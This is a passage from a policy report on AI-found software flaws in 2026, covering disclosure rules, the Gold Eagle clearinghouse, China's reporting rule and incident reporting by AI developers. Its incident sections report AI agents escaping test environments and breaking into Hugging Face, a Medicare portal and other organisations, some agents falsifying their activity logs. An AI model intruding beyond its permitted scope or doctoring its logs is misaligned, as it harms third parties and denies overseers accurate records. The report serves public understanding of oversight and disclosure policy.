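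The 14 days that the developers reportedly asked for may be enough when the tests already exist. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and testers can do several runs at once. Fourteen days would be too short if a model solved every existing test and the government had to build a harder one. That seems increasingly likely, since AISI did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. A government that kept harder tests ready could ask for a shorter review, but keeping them ready would cost far more than $10 million a year.

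## Disclosing the software flaws that models find

Anyone who runs a cyber-capable model on real software may find flaws that an attacker could use, and then has to decide whom to tell. Companies and independent researchers mostly follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. American agencies follow their own procedure, which lets them keep some flaws secret for spying. Since July 2026 the government has also run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI.

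### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program that water companies use to run their pumps over the internet. The flaw lets an attacker skip the login page. Coordinated disclosure would go roughly like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real, because models also report flaws that don't exist.
2. The finder tells the program's maker privately and names a date for publication, customarily 90 days later.
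3. The maker reproduces the flaw, writes a patch and tests that the patch doesn't break anything else.
4. The maker releases the patch with a short public notice. The flaw gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
5. Water companies install the patch.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks after the patch.

If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator for help, often CISA in the United States. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency may publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact an unresponsive maker, even if no patch exists. Without a deadline, a maker could leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

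A deadline designed for single flaws works badly when reports arrive in batches. If the pump program's maker can fix 10 flaws a month and receives 60 reports on one day, it will have fixed 30 after 90 days. The finder must publish the other 30 unpatched or ignore its own deadline. Large companies now handle far bigger batches. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier, and a recent Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

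### Checking, patching and installing

Checking a reported flaw has become cheap. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* describes a Microsoft tool that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The editorial also says Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, so the total time and cost of checking can still be large.

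Patching flaws is slower than finding them. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* draws on internal Microsoft records from May. In April alone, Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A manager told engineers that they were in "a mad dash" to catch up before 31 May, when the company expected outsiders to have similar tools. Microsoft fixed the critical and important flaws first and planned to deal with "moderate" ones later.

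Some such ranking is unavoidable, but a better model can make it wrong. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". In the same talk, he said his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run commands. ProPublica notes that Mythos can also combine several flaws into one attack. A maker that ignores minor flaws therefore needs to check them again when a stronger model comes out.

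Installing patches takes the longest. SecurityWeek cites Verizon's finding that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before, and fully patched only 26% of such flaws. Hurrying is also risky. An internal communications system at the NSA went down in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been installing patches for a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). A water company with two technicians has good reason to test a patch before installing it on the systems that run its pumps.

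Attackers can use that time, because a patch shows them which part of the program changed. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers attribute most of the increase to flaws that were already public, and that they think attackers may be using AI to work backwards from patches and announcements. One group exploited an AI-found flaw in remote-access software within four days of its publication.

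The danger from any single flaw is still small. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026, although that figure will rise as attackers exploit more of them. The Business Times reported in July that the US government's catalogue showed no increase in exploited flaws, so the evidence for an increase depends partly on which count is used.

### A good case that nearly went wrong

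The best-known disclosure of 2026 concerned flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, that let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion article by a security researcher, describes what happened. The people who found the flaws used AI models, including OpenAI's, and told PHP's maintainers privately in August. The maintainers worked on a fix with OpenAI and outside researchers for two months. On 21 October the NSA advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to take their websites offline.

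Amazon had seen someone try to exploit the flaws four days before they became public. Within days of publication, attackers were breaking into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The early attacker may have found the flaws independently or learned of the coming fix. Either way, if the maintainers had used the full 90 days, attackers might have had about another month to exploit the flaws before a patch was available.

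### The developers' own policies

No general American law requires a company to report a flaw that its model finds in someone else's software. AI developers set their own rules, which differ mainly in how much pressure they put on the software's maker.

| Developer | Time for the maker | What the public learns meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days, with an optional 45 more, then publication | Totals of reports and patches |
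| Google's Project Zero | 90 days, and usually 30 more before details if a patch is ready in time | The maker, the product and the deadline |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | No routine notice of unpatched flaws |

The Anthropic deadlines come from Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026). Google's row describes the policy its security research team adopted in July 2025, which Google also began applying to flaws found by its AI tool, Big Sleep. OpenAI published its policy in June 2025 and argued that rigid deadlines put unhelpful pressure on software developers.

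OpenAI's approach suits volunteers who receive more reports than they can handle, such as those who asked Anthropic to slow down. But without a deadline, outsiders can't tell when a fix is late, and a large company could put it off. Google's approach seems a better compromise for commercial software. A customer who sees that a supplier has had a report for 80 days can ask about it, while an attacker learns only that a flaw exists somewhere in the product. Even that may become useful to attackers with powerful models, because they would know which product to search.

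### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for spying, police work or attack. The Trump administration published the rules in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that people were worried the government was secretly stockpiling exploits, and that hackers had recently used leaked government tools in large attacks. One of these attacks, WannaCry, disrupted British hospitals.

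The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable" and overriding interest in using the flaw. Ten bodies sit on its Equities Review Board:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and Cyber Command
- the CIA
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
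- the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs
- the State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy departments
- the White House budget office

An agency that finds a flaw submits it and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The NSA, which runs the process's secretariat, tells the other members within one business day, and those with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, the board decides, by vote if necessary. A member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. After a decision to disclose, the government should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

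The board has options between the two. It can tell power companies how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, for example, or limit how agencies use it. The members weigh four kinds of consideration:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.
- **Operations:** how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police or military work, and whether agencies have another way in.
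- **Business:** how American companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
- **Foreign relations:** how other countries would react.

Of these questions, models particularly affect whether somebody else will find the flaw, because they make that more likely. If others have a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance that they find it before the board's first annual review is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, that figure rises to 93%. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, a year is a long time to wait before reviewing the decision.

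Some evidence suggests that different teams can find the same flaws. The security company Xint says in Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026) that it reproduced several of Mythos's discoveries and found 12 more zero-days in the same programs. Reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it independently, and Xint sells this kind of work. Still, the 12 new flaws suggest that a model's first search leaves many flaws for others to find.

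Several kinds of flaw fall outside the process:

- flaws that are already public
- weaknesses that come from setting up a product badly
- flaws covered by an agreement with a foreign or private partner, or connected with certain sensitive operations; the details are in a classified annex
- flaws that a private finder never gives to the government
- flaws that people report to CISA for coordinated disclosure

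The exception for partners could matter more as agencies use commercial models. An agency might buy a flaw from a contractor whose terms forbid disclosure, and the board would then not decide in the usual way whether to disclose it.

### One flaw in three hands

If the same model finds the pump program's login flaw on 1 March, what happens next depends on who is running the model.

| Who finds it | Rule | Result |
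|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own disclosure policy | The maker hears privately, and Anthropic publishes on 30 May, or on 14 July with the extension |
| A water company with early access | Its contracts, and custom | The company may tell the maker or CISA; if CISA contacts the maker that day and gets no answer, it may publish from 15 April |
| The NSA | The VEP | If the board discloses the flaw, the maker probably hears within weeks; if not, the maker may hear nothing before the review a year later |

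The danger to the water supply is the same in all three rows. If Anthropic and the NSA both find the flaw, the board's decision hardly matters, because Anthropic's report will lead to a patch anyway.

Some cases fit more than one row. If one of the engineers whom Anthropic reportedly placed inside the NSA found the pump flaw there, Anthropic's policy would favour telling the maker, but the agency's secrecy rules would favour silence and would presumably take precedence. The water company could also tell the NSA about the flaw under a confidentiality agreement, in which case the exception for partners might apply.

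### Gold Eagle

On 14 July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 had directed the Treasury to create. It is meant to confirm software flaws, help distribute patches and keep organisations from duplicating each other's searches. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon, and officials said they would also use frontier models such as Mythos to look for flaws.

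Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. A report follows this path, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026):

1. A company or researcher submits a flaw found with AI. Nobody has to take part.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks the report, removes duplicates and ranks what remains.
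3. A report that qualifies opens a case in VINCE, the platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. The finder, the maker and the coordinators can discuss a fix there.
4. The maker writes a patch, and the clearinghouse helps tell agencies and infrastructure operators which patches matter most.

CISA's own description supports the order above, although Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* puts VINCE before Gold Eagle. A notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* said that a new version of VINCE, called VINCE-NT, would open on 17 September and that CISA would require it for all reports after 17 November.

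Gold Eagle coordinates work but can't force software makers to fix flaws, as SC Media points out. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle could do real good if it confirmed reports and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers, but she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts. Alex Stamos saw no need for the clearinghouse and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. His employer sells AI security tools, but his point about CISA doesn't depend on that, since Congress had already given the agency this role.

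### What protects the person who reports

A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems may worry that it is providing evidence to its regulators or to people who might sue it. A lawyer raised this concern in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The worry is understandable because the Treasury runs Gold Eagle and also contains the office that supervises national banks.

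The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When its conditions apply, it shields a company from some lawsuits over sharing the information, exempts the information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. K&L Gates warns that this protection isn't automatic and a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the government. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. A senior official told reporters at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

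Independent researchers have weaker protection. Justice Department policy is that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing, and a later administration can change it. Researchers who don't trust the policy can report flaws under a pseudonym through the CERT Coordination Center's form.

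The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) suggests that the administration could add protections through the terms of participation. A clear written promise about what regulators may do with a bank's reports would be more useful to the bank than the general statements made at the launch.

### Volume and results

Officials have said much more about Gold Eagle's ambitions than about its results. The White House claimed at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. On 28 October Gazlay said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but that figure is the capacity officials want rather than the number of reports received.

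Staffing could limit this capacity even if the software works well. Suppose an analyst can review five cases a day and works 230 days a year. Reviewing 100,000 cases a year would take about 87 analysts. If the software can safely dismiss 90% of them, about nine analysts could review the rest. But a mistaken dismissal could leave a serious flaw unpatched.

In their accounts through October, officials didn't say how many flaws Gold Eagle had confirmed, how many makers had issued patches as a result, or how long this took. Moussouris had asked in August for a baseline, so that people could later tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. Without one, officials could credit the clearinghouse with patches that makers would have issued anyway.

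### Could the clearinghouse supply exploits?

The Treasury consults the NSA's director on the clearinghouse, under a clause quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a company could reasonably fear that its report will reach people who want to use the flaw before anyone fixes it.

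CISA's best answer is that reports to its disclosure programme don't go through the VEP, so the intelligence agencies can't use the board to stop CISA from telling the software's maker. CISA has held this position for years. Bradbury's *CISA launches security bug reporting program* describes the same rule in an earlier directive. But CISA's statement of the rule predates Gold Eagle, and it is unclear whether the rule covers reports that the Treasury or the Pentagon receives first.

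The promise also protects only disclosure. It doesn't bar an intelligence agency from reading a report and using the flaw before targets install a patch. If a maker takes 45 days to issue a patch and a foreign target takes another 43 to install it, the agency has 88 days to use the flaw. A written ban on using clearinghouse reports for attacks would be better, especially if someone outside the NSA checked who had read each report.

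Carnegie Mellon's role offers some reassurance, because its Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre, like MITRE. But the Pentagon sponsors the institute, and K&L Gates notes that such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors. This may conflict with the secrecy that companies expect.

The NSA has also publicly supported coordinated disclosure. The day after the launch, it joined CISA and foreign partners in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). That guidance is for software makers and online services, so it barely covers what the NSA does with flaws the agency itself learns about.

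The NSA would probably gain only modestly from Gold Eagle, though the worry about exploits is reasonable. The agency can run Mythos itself and keep the flaws it finds if the board agrees. A flaw from Gold Eagle is less attractive because the software's maker probably knows about it already or soon will. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs a private clearinghouse, also expects most finders to report flaws to the maker first.

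Theft may be the greater danger. Moussouris calls a central store of unpatched flaws a "juicy target", since one successful break-in could give a foreign agency flaws in hundreds of products. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the reports without leaks. In their public descriptions, they don't specify which staff at the NSA or Cyber Command can read reports, whether anyone reviews the access records, or whether agencies may use a flaw before the patch comes out.

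### China's 48-hour rule

China requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the government, whereas the United States only invites such reports. China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, give a maker two days after learning of a flaw to report it to the industry ministry. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid people to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

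Few makers can write, test and distribute a patch in two days, so the Chinese government will usually know about a flaw while customers are still exposed. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports of flaws can pass from the ministry to bodies connected with Chinese intelligence. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped explain a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days. There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can get these reports, but the case that hackers have used them is weaker, because Microsoft inferred the connection from timing.

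The Chinese government can also punish companies that report flaws to others first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, to its maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

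The rule also creates a difficulty for American developers. If the invented pump program came from a Chinese company and Anthropic reported the flaw on 1 March, the ministry would have it by 3 March. Anthropic would have followed good practice and still given a foreign government a possible way into American water systems. If Anthropic didn't report the flaw, the maker couldn't write a patch and the water companies would stay exposed to anyone else who found it. Anthropic could warn the water companies first so they could take the program off the internet, but a warning to many customers is hard to keep secret.

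An American company can still refuse to send anything to Gold Eagle, whereas a Chinese software maker must report flaws to its government. CISA also tries to tell makers and the public about flaws. If American law required companies to report flaws, Gold Eagle would receive more reports. But unless the law clearly kept those reports from agencies that carry out cyberattacks, foreign customers would have the same reason to distrust American software makers that American customers now have to distrust Chinese ones.

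## Reporting incidents caused by developers' own models

A developer can take some credit for reporting a flaw its model finds in somebody else's software, but reporting that its model broke into somebody else's computers means admitting its own failure. Such break-ins happened several times in 2026 while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing models. Both companies told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

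### Why a developer might wait, and why it might not

The first legal risk comes from computer-crime law. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet and led to its author's conviction. OpenAI could answer that it never intended the attack, but reporting an incident early gives prosecutors and plaintiffs evidence before the company's lawyers know what happened.

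Developers also have reason to delay reports because of how investors and regulators might react. A company that is raising money would rather announce a break-in once it can also announce a fix. Developers had also seen in June that a report of a minor jailbreak could lead to two of Anthropic's models being taken off the market, and a real break-in would be a much stronger reason for restrictions.

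Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave another explanation for the company's slowness in Australia. OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, he said in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Waiting a day or two for that reason is fair, because a wrong report could send the victim looking in the wrong place. But the victim can search its own records in the meantime, so it is a poor reason to wait a month.

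Disorganisation may explain some of the delay. Sam Altman didn't mention the break-in when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. Kwon said Altman did not know about it, although others at OpenAI did. Former employees of AI companies also told British MPs about contracts and financial pressures that can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

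The best commercial reason to report early is that the victim may discover the incident first and make it public. The developer may also need the victim to help contain the damage, for example by cancelling stolen passwords. And a late report can reduce trust more than the incident itself. In Australia, the prime minister called the direct consequences of the break-in minor, but the delay in reporting it became a national controversy.

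### Three cases compared

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack affected OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers.

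An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company discovered the break-in while reviewing old tests in August, after the Hugging Face attack. It then emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

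Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had left their testing environments and broken into three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of the misconfigured tests to April. Anthropic began a long investigation after the Hugging Face attack, so it probably found the breaches in the second half of July.

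The Medicare dates in the table are Australian and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* gives the date of OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 9–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Developer discovers it | 20 July | By 12 August | Probably late July |
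| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September | Unclear |
| Public learns of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Break-in to discovery | 11 days | 54 days | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Discovery to notice | Same day | 29 days | Unclear |
| Break-in to publication | 7 days | About 14 weeks | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

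OpenAI's same-day notice to Hugging Face is weak evidence that it would report such incidents voluntarily, because Hugging Face had already made the incident public. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could probably have kept quiet, since Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. To its credit, OpenAI sent the email anyway, but the flaw had stayed open for another 29 days, when anyone else could have used it. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, the day its staff confirmed the flaw.

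The public also had to wait for details of the Hugging Face hack. By late July, Hugging Face had published a long report, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's 37-page account followed on 26 August, along with a 91-page review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says the period began on 26 June. Either way, they could not fully examine what OpenAI knew beforehand. Mission Local reports that the reviewers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated. It also reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, so the 11 days in the table may understate how long the company had warning signs.

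### Why a government may also prefer silence

On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the security chief at Services Australia, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about Medicare "without mutual agreement". Staff in the minister's office had noticed that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents and wanted to know whether it would disclose this one next.

Officials had some good reasons for wanting time before publication. Technicians were still checking whether the agent had done more than OpenAI said, and were fixing other weaknesses in the same service. Publicity might have attracted attackers. But the portal had been offline for three days by then, so publication would have been less dangerous than a week earlier.

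The government also had reasons to be embarrassed. Nobody read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. If a government can veto publication, it can hide its own mistakes along with the developer's.

A government that wants AI agents for its own hacking has another motive for secrecy, because a public account of an escape might reveal flaws it could exploit or increase pressure to limit such agents. There is no evidence that this motive affected any of the three cases. Just Security proposes that officials tell several congressional committees when AI agents exceed their limits in American government operations, and make as much public as possible. Congress would then learn about failures even if neither the agency nor its contractor wanted to discuss them.

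### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, covering five stages, for developers that train or test AI agents. National Law Review calls this the first government effort of its kind.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls, such as minimal permissions and tightly limited network access. 2. Get staff ready with drills, and assess the risk before starting. |
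| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitoring and keep agents from tampering with it. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse the evidence. 6. Shut down the activity and pause similar agents. |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment works before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public. |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator has set. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system itself.

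The Hugging Face and Medicare cases seem to fit, because OpenAI had asked for a test result and some research, not a break-in. Anthropic's cases are less clear. If a model is told to attack a practice target and a configuration mistake leads it to a real company, the developer could argue that the model was following instructions. But the agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident, which makes that argument harder to make.

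The definition leaves out agents that an outsider has hijacked. If a criminal plants hidden instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. This exclusion makes sense for studying why agents disobey their operators, but a hospital whose records an agent steals needs the same warning whether the agent was hijacked or acted on its own.

A developer should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those that were only a route to the final target. It should give their security teams timelines and transcripts, and make any legally required reports. After that, the agencies invite the developer to send details of incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should explain which systems the agent entered, what it did without permission, and why.

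A near-miss report can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But it may also describe an unpatched flaw, which raises the same worry about the NSA as a report to Gold Eagle does. Under the practices, developers should patch or report the flaws an agent exploited before restarting the agent, which eases that worry a little.

National Law Review mentions no fixed deadline in the practices and no penalty for ignoring them. It predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable care, which would give them some force in lawsuits. For example, a developer sued after telling a victim a month late would have to explain why it ignored federal advice.

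### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 is the main American rule in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Rule | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
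|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

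The California figures come from McGuireWoods (2025), which also says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

The state said none of this applied to the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. As passed, the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

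The law has another category of incident, in which models deceive their developer to escape its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs, so a stricter official might have demanded a report.

The EU rule is more likely to cover such an attack, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The rule would be harder to apply to the unreleased model that entered the Medicare portal.

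### How much the rules change the calculation

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $50 million in lost business and new restrictions, while staying silent costs $200 million if somebody finds out and nothing otherwise. A developer that cares only about money will report if the chance of getting caught is above 50/200, or 25%. The next table shows how that threshold changes if a rule covers the incident and the developer always pays the maximum penalty when caught.

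| Rule | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is above |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| California's $1 million penalty | 24.9% |
| New York's $3 million penalty | 24.6% |
| EU penalty for a company with $20 billion in turnover | 6.3% |
| No penalty, but legal protection cuts the cost of reporting to $30 million | 15% |

The state penalties make almost no difference on their own. OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing past incidents, so California's maximum equals about two days of that work. Companies often obey laws with small penalties, though, and a clear duty would have settled the question OpenAI says it was struggling with. But the advocacy group ARI points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's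 suspicions. The law's protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more than its fines. If that protection raised the chance of getting caught from 10% to 30%, the developer in the example would report the incident.

Deadlines have a different weakness. They start when the developer discovers or confirms the incident, so a developer can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 14 days, and a 72-hour limit by 26 days. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

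In August, OpenAI itself asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This would deal with part of the problem. It would be a relatively small burden for OpenAI, since the company was already increasing its monitoring and competitors would have to do the same.

### What the inquiries led to

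Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their models. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government has not released the full review, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

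OpenAI seems unlikely to face punishment in Australia. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in October and promised to notify victims immediately in future. The company has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

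A parliamentary committee then made 46 recommendations, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants clear deadlines and a rule that regulators can't penalise a company based on what it is required to report, though they could still investigate independently. This would reduce the legal risk of reporting without excusing the incident, so it looks better than a larger fine alone. As of early December, none of the recommendations was law.

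The American inquiries have produced less. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI but had little success by September. A federal bill would require developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight, but in October the United States still had no general reporting requirement of this kind.

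*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which OpenAI opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

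## Allied governments, rival states and open-weight models

Foreign governments have their own stake in what a developer and its home government agree. Australia found out in September that an American company's AI agent had broken into one of its government systems. Other allies had learned in June that the US government could take away models they were using.

A bank in Paris and a bank in Chicago may use the same payment program. If the Chicago bank uses a cyber-capable model to find a flaw in it, the program's maker can issue a patch that protects both. But the Paris bank also has its own settings and in-house programs, which nobody in Chicago will check, so it needs the model too. The model's developer would like to sell it to the Paris bank. The American government may hesitate to allow the sale because it fears the model will be stolen or because its intelligence agencies would rather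 keep the model to themselves.

### What allies lost and gained in 2026

In June, organisations in more than 15 countries joined Project Glasswing, but the directive against foreign users soon cut them off from Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses using the two banned models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment. Some had to stop mid-task, and most had no remedy under their contracts.

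At first the Commerce Department made no exception for allies, though an earlier rule might have given it a basis for one. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025. It placed the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

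French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. According to Ferren, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reportedly told G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Woodward and Rogoyski were still calling for guarantees of continued access in August. The European Union aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including for four or five computing centres with about 100,000 processors each, but it would have to import the processors.

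Britain has more access than most allies because its AI Security Institute tests models for their developers. That arrangement continued after the June dispute. The institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of a Chinese model on 23 July, and in December the British institute reported results for OpenAI's newest models, tested with their safeguards off. But permission to test a model doesn't let a British hospital use it for cyber defence, and ordinary British customers lost access to Fable 5 in June like everyone else.

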